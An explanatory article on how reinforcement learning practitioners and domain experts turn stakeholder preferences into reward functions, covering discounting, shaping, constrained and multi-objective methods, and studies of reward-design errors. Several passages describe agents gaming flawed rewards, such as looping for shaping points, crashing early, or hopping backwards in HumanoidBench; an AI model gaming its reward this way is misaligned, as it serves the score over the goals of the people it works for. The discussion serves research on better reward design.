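# How domain experts and reinforcement learning practitioners turn stakeholder preferences into a reward function

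## Reward functions and the people who shape them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to get a high score. The reward function is the rule that determines the score. Researchers have used the method to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. Textbook exercises usually supply the reward function, but in practical work somebody has to write it. Few people know both how to do that and how the task itself works, as a doctor, driver or game designer would. Textbooks offer little help. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard text on how to write a reward function when no measure of performance already exists.

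### What the agent maximises

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In chess the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a robot arm the state includes the position and speed of every joint, and an action sets an acceleration for each. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

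The agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory τ:

G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories. The learning algorithm therefore searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

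Some returns are easy to interpret. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give two examples. If an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is the negative of the time taken. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its probability of winning.

The discount factor, γ, can change which behaviour scores best. If one choice gives 1 point now and another gives 2 points a step later, the second scores higher only when γ is above 0.5. Driving software often works in steps of a tenth of a second. Knox calculates that with steps of this length and γ = 0.99, a common value, a reward keeps only a tenth of its value after 22.9 seconds. At that rate, a collision one minute ahead counts for about a quarter of one per cent of a collision now, a discount no driver would apply. Knox therefore separates the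 discount factor that defines the task from the one a learning algorithm uses internally for stability, and advises against discounting in the task itself when the task has a natural end.

### A reward function as a ranking

A reward function and a discount factor together give every trajectory a return, and so rank all trajectories from best to worst. They also rank gambles over trajectories by expected return, and any policy in an uncertain world is such a gamble.

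Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward may change it. If an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to each step's reward means it gains a point per step instead, so the slowest route becomes the best one. A nurse therefore cannot sensibly say how many points an agent should lose for a patient's fall without knowing how many points everything else is worth.

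Knox uses a driving example that shows how plausible reward values can favor a dangerous policy, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) takes it up. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

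| Option | Expected return | Place by return | Place most people would give it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine chances in ten of a safe trip, one in ten of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that drives badly, choosing between the last two policies (driving and staying parked), will drive. The right-hand column is an assumption rather than a poll result, but the assumption seems safe. The example is instructive because the three certain outcomes are in the right order, so a practitioner who checked only those with an experienced driver would have found nothing to correct. The error is in the distances between the numbers, and it shows only when someone considers probabilities. With these values, driving has a higher expected reward than parking until the chance of a crash reaches one in six.

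Reward alignment is the extent to which a reward function ranks trajectories, and probability distributions over them, as a stakeholder would. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use "human-aligned" in nearly the same sense, to describe a reward function that follows a given preference ordering over trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues treat alignment as a matter of degree and propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure it.

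A reward function should rank suboptimal policies correctly, as well as ensure that the best policy is the one people want. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this matters because training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated task, such as most of those in robotics. Muslimani and colleagues add that when an agent learns while already at work, its behaviour during learning matters as much as its final behaviour.

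### Stakeholder, domain expert, practitioner

A stakeholder is anyone whose preferences the agent's behaviour ought to serve. A domain expert knows the task well but does not know reinforcement learning. A practitioner knows reinforcement learning, and builds and trains the agent. Stakeholders are defined by their interest in the result and the other two by what they know, so a stakeholder can easily also be a domain expert or a practitioner. A game designer who wants a computer opponent to play in a certain style is both stakeholder and domain expert. A programmer training a robot to tidy their own kitchen is both stakeholder and practitioner, with almost no one else involved.

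A reward function can have many stakeholders. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large, and note that the weight each deserves may differ between makes of car, and even between regions for the same car. Some of these people never ride in the car, and few are experts on driving software.

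Muslimani and colleagues describe a domain expert who cannot define a reward function and instead states preferences, constraints or desired outcomes. The practitioner then has to design or choose a reward function that satisfies them. They call this arrangement typical of real applications but cite no survey showing how common it is. An experienced driver, for example, might say "never tailgate", "better late than frightened" and "get there by nine". These are a prohibition, a comparison and a target, and none has a numerical weight. The practitioner has to decide what to measure, when to measure it, and how much delay is acceptable to avoid a given amount of fright. The driver has views on all of these choices but has not stated them, and may never see the reward function that results.

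Muslimani and colleagues also call the domain expert "another stakeholder", which treats two roles as one. That is right for the game designer, but less so in a hospital, where the doctor knows the task but the patient lives with the outcome. The doctor's ranking of two treatments is then only evidence, though possibly very good evidence, of what the patient would want.

### Sparse rewards and shaping

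The task metric is the measure of success that people actually care about, and it is often all or nothing. A reward function that matches it exactly might give 1 upon success and 0 otherwise (Allievi, Stone and colleagues, 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*). Such a reward is sparse. An agent that starts out acting more or less at random may go for a very long time without succeeding, and so have nothing to learn from. Practitioners therefore tend to substitute a dense reward, which gives feedback along the way. Adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster is called reward shaping.

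The agent may pursue the hints for their own sake. In Knox's example, an agent should quickly reach a goal square on a grid. If it gets a point for every move towards the goal, it can earn the most points by stepping back and forth without ever arriving. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who gets credit for beating yesterday's time and no penalty for getting slower. The runner can earn the most credit by alternately improving and backsliding indefinitely.

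Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to shaping that lacks a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rating of how promising it is, and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. The agent therefore gains reward for progress and loses it for backsliding. Over an endless run, the extras cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount and keep their order. Muslimani and colleagues proved that the order is also preserved for gambles if those being compared share the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, some potential will reverse a preference.

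Most reward functions have no such guarantee. Knox observes that in practice most problems have only one reward function, which is already shaped, so the same formula combines what people want with what helps the agent learn. A domain expert would struggle to tell which terms express what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing rewards automatically, still describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from but may distort the goal and rewards that match the goal but give the agent too little guidance.

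### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that some reward function would capture what the stakeholder wants, if only someone could find it. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, is the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when that is true. They take a goal to be a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

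- Completeness: of any two options, the stakeholder ranks one higher or is indifferent. "I can't compare those" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
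- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible continuations multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends on that step alone.

The first four axioms come from classical expected utility theory. They guarantee a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom removes that dependence.

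Reasonable people break these conditions. Someone may like driving to work but refuse to accept any chance of a crash, however small. No probability of a crash would make them indifferent between driving and staying home, which violates continuity. Preferences that include a limit can violate independence, as in this taxi version of an abstract example from Bowling and colleagues. Suppose a firm wants the highest expected fares, subject to an expected rate of at most one collision per thousand days. A careful policy earns 10 a day with half a collision per thousand days, while a fast one earns 12 with one and a half. The firm prefers the careful policy because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the taxi goes out at all. Both policies fall within the limit, and the firm prefers the fast one because it earns 6 a day on average, against 5 for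 the careful one. This reversal violates independence, and no choice of rewards can reproduce it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise argues that having several aims does not rule out a single reward, but that an aim in the form of a minimum requirement can.

Skalse and Abate prove a more restrictive result. When an agent has several objectives, a single step-by-step reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out maximising the lowest-scoring objective, except in degenerate cases, and putting the objectives in strict order of priority. A single reward also generally cannot express caution about the total reward, such as preferring a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. They also rule out goals about what the agent could have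 done, such as always being able to return to the start.

The two papers differ partly because Skalse and Abate keep the states fixed, while Bowling and colleagues let the designer enlarge them and show that a reward can then express some goals it otherwise could not. For example, a passenger may want to take the scenic road one way and the motorway the other, in either order. No reward can capture this goal if the state is only the car's position, but one can if the state also records the outward route. This is limited good news for practitioners, because it means that some of an expert's wishes require a new measurement rather than better weights.

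The driving example is a milder case than any of these. Preferring to stay parked rather than run a one-in-ten risk of a crash breaks none of the five conditions. The reward function had the wrong numbers, and different ones would represent this preference. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing a reward function from preferences that meet all five conditions, but the practitioner doesn't yet have those preferences, only a few remarks about tailgating.

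## Ways to divide the work between expert and practitioner

A driver who says "never tailgate" can leave a practitioner to turn the remark into code, or can write the code personally. The driver can also watch the agent and say which trips were better, limit how often it may follow too closely, or choose from several trained agents. A project can combine these arrangements. They differ in how much the expert tells the practitioner, and so in how much the practitioner has to guess.

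| Arrangement | What the expert supplies | What the practitioner still decides | What it costs the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert describes, practitioner codes | Goals, prohibitions and examples, in words | What to measure and every weight | Some conversations |
| Expert writes the reward | A formula or program | Which quantities the program can read | Learning to code and to think in returns |
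| Expert judges behaviour | Comparisons between trajectories | Which trajectories to show, and what form the inferred reward takes | Dozens of judgements or more, spread over training |
| Expert sets limits | Events, and how often each may happen | The main reward, and how to detect each event | Turning wishes into events and rates |
| Expert chooses among finished policies | A list of objectives, then a choice | How to measure the objectives, and which policies to offer | Studying the results of many policies |

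An expert who has never trained an agent has no reason to ask about the discount factor, the scale of the rewards or the rule for ending a run, so the practitioner tends to end up choosing all three. The practitioner may copy the discount factor from earlier software even if it doesn't suit the task. When there is more than one reward, scale affects how much each one counts. A comfort reward that runs from 0 to 10 will outweigh a safety reward that runs from 0 to 1, even though nobody decided that comfort mattered more. Scale seems less important when there is only one reward. *CRAFT* (2025), which uses AI models to coach teams of robots, has a standing instruction to keep the total reward between 0 and 1.

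The effect of the rule for ending a run depends on whether the rewards are positive or negative. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that earns bonuses may put off the end of a run to collect more of them, while one that receives penalties may try to end it as soon as possible. If an expert asks only for more room around cyclists, for example, a simulated car might lose a point for every second it spends close to one. When a crash ends the run and adds little further penalty, the car may score well by crashing early.

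### Describing the task to a practitioner

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the usual routine with the example of a reservoir that supplies farms and a hydroelectric plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a smaller penalty for every time step when farms are short of water, and a reward for power output. The engineer then trains an agent, checks its behaviour, changes the numbers and trains again until the behaviour seems acceptable.

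They object that the engineer works half blind, trying only a few of the possible reward functions, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. Doubling the reward for power also does not double the power produced. Their more serious complaint is that engineers end up deciding how much flood risk to accept for how much irrigation by guessing at weights, when that decision belongs to a government. The result is also hard to explain afterwards. If someone asks why a robot broke a vase, an agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and the owner could say whether that was a good trade.

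Builders of expert systems met the same difficulty in the 1980s. These programs reasoned from formal rules, which "knowledge engineers" wrote after interviewing specialists. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the specialists often could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and turning what they did say into rules took long collaboration. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed the engineers at several academic laboratories. An early report, Forsythe and Buchanan's *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989), found problems in how the engineers interviewed specialists and in how they thought about the task.

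Daniel Roy summarises Forsythe's later findings in a student essay, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*. The engineers interviewed specialists but did not watch them work, so they recorded what the specialists believed they did. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom the engineers took to represent the whole field. The engineers also assumed that all useful knowledge was in the expert's head, and so missed the knowledge contained in workplace routines. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, connect the habit of consulting one expert with a belief that knowledge consists of rules that hold everywhere. Not everyone accepted Forsythe's account, and her collected essays include a published response to it. Roy partly blames the tools, since engineers who could store only formal rules came to think of knowledge as formal rules. A reinforcement learning practitioner who can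 use only one number per time step may similarly come to think of an expert's preferences as numbers.

Purdue University's *Knowledge Acquisition*, a set of teaching notes, recommends watching experts solve real problems before discussing those problems with them, then having them work through more problems aloud and give the reason for each step. This advice carries over easily to reward design, as does the notes' warning that experts tend to rationalise what they do. In an expert system, a specialist could read a rule and object to it, and could trace a conclusion back to the rules behind it. A reward function is harder to check because it affects behaviour only through training, so a doctor may approve every line of it and still dislike the resulting agent.

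Decision analysis offers a more encouraging precedent. The analyst helps someone facing a hard choice work out what they want, but leaves the decision to them. Shi and Knox take their method for eliciting objectives from Ralph Keeney, who in 1992 advised people to decide what they value before looking at the alternatives. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models play both roles, the stakeholder and the facilitator.

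How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems that mention experts or expertise, and found that authors often left "expert" undefined and used experts mainly for textbook knowledge, for example to label data. That review covers machine learning in general. For reinforcement learning, Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, lists how best to draw knowledge out of subject-matter experts as an open question. Taylor divides a project into six phases and considers reinforcement learning specialists useful in all six, subject-matter experts in four and lay people in one. This is one researcher's judgement, but it gives experts a role well beyond an opening interview.

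### Writing the reward, or judging behaviour

A domain expert who writes the reward function doesn't need a practitioner to translate for them. Taylor thinks that automatic methods need a lot of work before they can easily outdo a problem definition that a subject-matter expert has designed with care. But writing a reward function takes skill in reinforcement learning. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* notes that in game studios the people who decide how a character should move are often not the engineers who program it, and that in larger teams it is unrealistic to expect designers to learn enough reinforcement learning to adjust the code. Another reason to keep the roles apart, according to Purdue University's notes, is that the deeper people's knowledge goes, the worse they are at describing their own logic. The next section covers the errors people make when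 they try anyway.

Judging behaviour is less demanding for the expert, who only needs to recognise good work. The Microsoft researchers tried this on a character that had to reach a goal behind two walls. When rewarded only for speed, the character scraped along the walls, but the researchers wanted it to take the more central path a human player would. They showed pairs of short clips of the speed-trained agent to a "designer", who picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the desired style. They trained a neural network on these choices to predict a style reward, trained the agent on style and speed together, and repeated the cycle with new clips.

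Fifty comparisons were enough to recover a preference about style, which the researchers measured as average distance from the nearest wall. Someone could have written that preference in one line. A style such as "stealthy", which nobody knows how to write down, would be a harder test, and the researchers expect more complex styles to need more comparisons. They also acted as the designer themselves, with a study of real users still to come. Shi and Knox propose a related method that fits weights to an expert's comparisons.

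Someone still has to decide how much weight to give style relative to speed. When style had too much weight, the agent moved to the point farthest from any wall and stayed there. The researchers got better results from potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. But if scraping along the wall was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterward, even if the designer wanted to discourage it. Shaping can change the style of the learned behavior only if several routes are equally good, training stops short of the best policy, or the program departs from the exact formula.

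They then let the designer state a minimum performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. This is easier for a designer to understand than a weighting such as "four parts style to one part task", which has no obvious meaning. The program gives style more weight while the agent has time to spare, and less as performance falls towards the minimum. In their tests, the agent began with a task reward of 150. When the minimum was also 150, the agent couldn't give up any task reward and stayed by the walls. As they lowered the minimum to 110, it kept farther from the walls.

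### Setting limits

Constrained reinforcement learning makes such limits part of the problem. The practitioner keeps one reward to maximise and adds a number of costs, each with a ceiling:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k, for k = 1, …, K

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_k(π) is its expected total of cost k, and d_k is the most of that cost the expert will accept. A standard way to solve the problem folds everything into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

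L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

Each λ_k, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty rate for one cost. The agent learns to raise L by changing its policy. Meanwhile the algorithm keeps adjusting the multipliers, with a step size η:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k(π) − d_k))

Suppose a game character may spend at most 1% of its time in lava. The multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 2, and the character spends 5% of its time in lava. The multiplier rises by 2 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.08, to 0.58, which increases the penalty for lava. If the character later cuts its time in lava to 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.01 per update, and the character can focus more on its main task. The multiplier is a weight, but the expert sets only the 1% limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

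Roy and colleagues, several of whom worked at Ubisoft La Forge, the game company's research group, first showed how badly hand-set weights can work. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it, and trained an agent for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of those agents also navigated well. Adding the lava requirement made 49 combinations, and two worked. With all three requirements there were 343 combinations, and none produced an agent that met the requirements and navigated well. A finer grid might have found one, but it would have required many more training runs.

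Roy and colleagues' remedy is to restrict costs to yes-or-no events, such as whether the character is in lava at a given step. The limit is then on how often the event happens, which a designer can set without knowing anything about the algorithm. With other kinds of cost, it can be hard to choose a limit, and one earlier team first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range was normal. Roy and colleagues also count every step equally when checking a limit, so discounting does not reduce the weight of late violations. A designer can also turn a forbidden event into a required one by swapping yes and no. This avoids switching between penalties and bonuses, which would change the agent's incentive to end the run.

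The method needed two changes before it could handle many limits at once. If a limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier grows without end. When the researchers forbade a character to touch the ground, its learning collapsed for this reason. An expert who says something must never happen could cause the same problem if zero is unattainable. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward sum to 1 prevented the collapse. With five limits together, the agent obeyed all of them but stopped trying to reach the goal. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of runs, and letting that requirement's multiplier strengthen the main reward until the agent met it. The agent then met every requirement, and a version with four limits also worked on a larger and more realistic game map.

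These results are good evidence that the algorithm can find weights that a person would struggle to find. The comparison with hand-set weights is slightly uneven because the grid agents trained for 3 million steps each and the five-limit agents for 10 million, but the 343 shorter runs still took far more compute than a single longer run. We can't tell from the experiments whether game designers would choose sensible events and frequencies, because the researchers chose them.

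An expert also has to know that this limit applies to the average over many runs. A character that avoids lava in 99 runs and stands in it for the whole of the hundredth has met a 1% limit, provided the runs are equally long. The limit also applies only to the trained agent, and the agent may break it many times while learning. Much other research on constrained methods aims at safety during training, which Roy and colleagues set aside.

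*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines robot tasks entirely through constraints, so the weights between objectives adjust automatically and nobody has to design a reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses constraints to mitigate reward hacking in a small simulated cleaning task.

### Choosing among finished policies

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each objective, so a policy's expected return is also a list. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. Training produces a set of policies, and the expert picks one after seeing what each achieves, without having to state any trade-off in advance. This partly reverses Keeney's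 advice, since the objectives still come first but the expert weighs them against each other only after training.

Which policies the expert gets to see depends on how the practitioner searches. The easiest way is to train for many different weighted sums of the objectives, and that can miss exactly the policy the expert would have picked. Suppose an agent controls a drug that relieves pain but causes drowsiness. It has three possible policies, which score 0 to 10 for pain relief and for alertness. Heavy dosing scores (10, 0), no dosing scores (0, 10) and light dosing scores (4, 4). None dominates another. Now give pain relief a weight of w and alertness a weight of 1 − w:

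- Heavy dosing scores 10w.
- No dosing scores 10(1 − w).
- Light dosing scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Light dosing never wins, because either heavy dosing or no dosing scores at least 5 whatever w is. Many nurses would still choose it, because it is the only policy under which a patient is neither in agony nor unconscious. If it scored (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. But (4, 4) lies below the straight line joining the other two points, and weighted sums can find only policies on the outer edge of the convex hull. Weights learned from an expert's comparisons have the same limitation. Preferring light dosing to heavy dosing implies that w is at most 0.4, and preferring it to no dosing implies that w is at least 0.6, so no w fits a nurse who holds both preferences.

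There is a respectable reply on behalf of weighted sums. Toss a coin for each patient and give heavy dosing on heads and none on tails. The average result is (5, 5), which beats light dosing on both counts. Hayes and colleagues explain that whether this is an improvement depends on whether the stakeholder cares about averages or about single runs. Suppose the nurse judges a result by the lower of its two scores:

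| Policy | Average relief | Average alertness | Lower of the two averages | Average of each patient's lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy dosing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No dosing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Light dosing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If u is the stakeholder's way of scoring a list of returns G, the fourth column is u(E[G]), the score of the average, and the last is E[u(G)], the average of the scores. The two always agree when u is a weighted sum, but can differ sharply when it is not. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. The average matters if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but each journey counts separately if the employer fines every late arrival. Medical decisions are usually like the second case because a patient lives with one outcome. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would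 probably object to having their drugs chosen at random.

The practitioner may settle this without noticing. If random mixing is acceptable and only averages matter, the policies on the convex hull are enough to build every trade-off worth having, and there are far fewer of them to compute. Light dosing is then excluded before the nurse sees the list. If mixing is unacceptable, the practitioner needs the whole Pareto front, which may take too much computation to find. The problem is harder still when single runs matter, because many standard algorithms add the value of what has happened so far to the value of what is left, and this doesn't work when u is non-linear. In 2021 Hayes and colleagues described this case as badly understudied.

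A limit on average alertness doesn't make light dosing the best policy either. If the goal is the most pain relief with an average alertness of at least 4, the best policy is to dose 60% of patients heavily and the rest not at all, which averages (6, 4). A limit on how many patients become too drowsy does work. If at most 1% of patients may fall below 4 for alertness, heavy dosing is ruled out for nearly everyone, and light dosing is the best policy for those patients. Capturing what the nurse wanted required a different measurement, a count of patients who were too drowsy. An ordinary penalty on that count could then select light dosing.

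No formal language for objectives fully removes these difficulties. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such languages, including ordinary rewards, several multi-objective forms and a logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The most expressive are probably impractical to optimise in general, and many of the others can each express goals that the alternatives cannot. Subramani and colleagues advise practitioners to know several and choose according to the task.

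As evidence that a menu of policies is worth the effort, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The original study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. A later study examined policies produced by combining the aims in several different ways, and some were better than any in the original. This supports the complaint by Hayes and colleagues that engineers stop at the first acceptable policy. It doesn't show how well experts choose from a long menu, and menus can get very long when there are many objectives. One analysis they cite, of buying a single tank, involved 17. When there are too many policies to display, the expert can compare a few, and a program can use the answers to narrow the search.

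Newer algorithms produce the menu with less computation. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one network that can generate a policy for any weighting, so a user could change the weights and get a new policy at once, without further training. If each weighting is a plain weighted sum, light dosing will still be missing from the menu. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that people's preferred trade-offs are hard to predict and change over time. For example, a robot's owner may want speed when power is plentiful but want to save energy when it is scarce. Both papers are about algorithms and don't address how a doctor or a dam operator would use the result.

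Seeing finished policies can also show the expert that the list of objectives was wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls city traffic, with total pollution as one of its objectives. Someone looks at a map of the policies' predicted effects and notices high pollution around a school. No choice of weights would have fixed this, because the total does not depend on where the pollution is. The practitioner has to split the objective in two and train again.

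## Mistakes people make when they write rewards

A reward function can fail to reflect a preference in four ways. The expert may never state the preference. The practitioner may know about it but not measure it, or measure it but give it the wrong weight. Or the practitioner may measure and weight it correctly, then lose it by changing the reward to make learning easier.

A driver who would rather be late than frightened may not mention it, because every sensible driver feels the same way. If the preference does come up, the practitioner needs a measurable proxy for fright, and hard braking is a rough one. Someone then has to decide how many minutes of delay one hard stop is worth. If the car learns slowly, the practitioner may also add a bonus for every metre it travels, which could easily outweigh the penalty for braking. Shi and Knox have separate steps for drawing out objectives, choosing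 what to measure and setting weights.

Specialists also leave requirements unstated. HumanoidBench, a set of test tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, includes rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes scripted robots that earn at least three quarters of the available reward by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. Presumably, nobody thought to specify that the robot should face forwards when walking.

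### How practitioners write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities who had all designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. The researchers whose published driving rewards were covered in an earlier survey had all used trial and error too, and nearly all of their rewards had flaws.

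The other answers suggest where stakeholders' preferences get lost. Respondents could tick several options, and 15 had started from a reward function that someone else had written, while only 10 had started from a performance objective for the task. Thirteen had changed the reward to help the agent learn after it stopped improving, and seven had changed it to correct a loophole the agent had found. Only two had checked a reward by scoring example trajectories.

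### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a toy task called Hungry-Thirsty, to see what mistakes they made. They call the participants experts, meaning experts in reinforcement learning. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 22 were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Some qualified as experts because they had passed a course.

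The agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and then stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

Participants wrote a reward function by giving a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents and thought aloud as they worked. Those who finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

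The participants could easily have written a correct reward that gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. This reward is the task metric, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. Practitioners seem to do this by habit. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants likewise chose dense rewards for a simulated lunar lander.

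The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the task metric did. This test doesn't depend on how well an agent learns, so a failure means the reward itself was wrong. The food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward had to work for all of their locations.

| Grid | Valid with food and water at adjacent corners | Valid with food and water at opposite corners |
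| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 6 (first 12 participants) | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 (other 18 participants) | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The researchers had switched to the smaller grid after watching the first participants struggle. Even so, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward that failed in at least some layouts. Eleven of those rewards worked in the easy layouts, so a practitioner who tested only those layouts would have missed the problem. Several later studies have reused the task, including *LiveTune* (2023) and work by Muslimani and colleagues.

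### Ranking states instead of returns

One participant, P25, reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the maximum reward, being both is worst and should get the minimum, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty.

| State | Task metric | P25's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
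| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

This is sensible as a ranking of states, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat. But Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever.

An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. In P25's grid, the food can be as far as nine steps from the water. Even if the agent is lucky enough to reach the food without getting thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it can eat for about ten steps before it has to walk back, hungry and thirsty.

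| What the agent does | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Walks back thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | about 0.13 | 3.7 |
| Stays at the water instead | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

Most trips go worse than this. The agent has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty. On the other 61% of trips, it turns back without eating. If the food is only three steps away, a lucky trip earns 7.9 in 16 steps, compared with 4.8 for staying put. But more than a quarter of these shorter trips also fail, so the two policies earn roughly the same reward.

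Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not be enough in the far layout, because the agent would still receive only penalties on failed trips. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem and said the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too high, since the agent would incur it on the way back to the water.

P25's numbers reflect a reasonable opinion about the states, but they would make more sense as potentials than as rewards. Ng and colleagues use potentials, which rate how promising each state is, for safe shaping. With potentials, the agent would earn reward for moving to a better state and gain nothing by staying at the water, because the rating would not change.

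The researchers sorted what the participants said into themes. They found that 83% had ranked states by how good they were, as P25 did, and only 30% had mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. They consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards, but it can't be the whole explanation, because 25 participants ranked states and only 16 submitted invalid rewards, so at least nine of those who ranked states submitted valid ones. Knowing about accumulation did not always prevent mistakes either. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 then submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it failed for that reason when the food and water were far apart.

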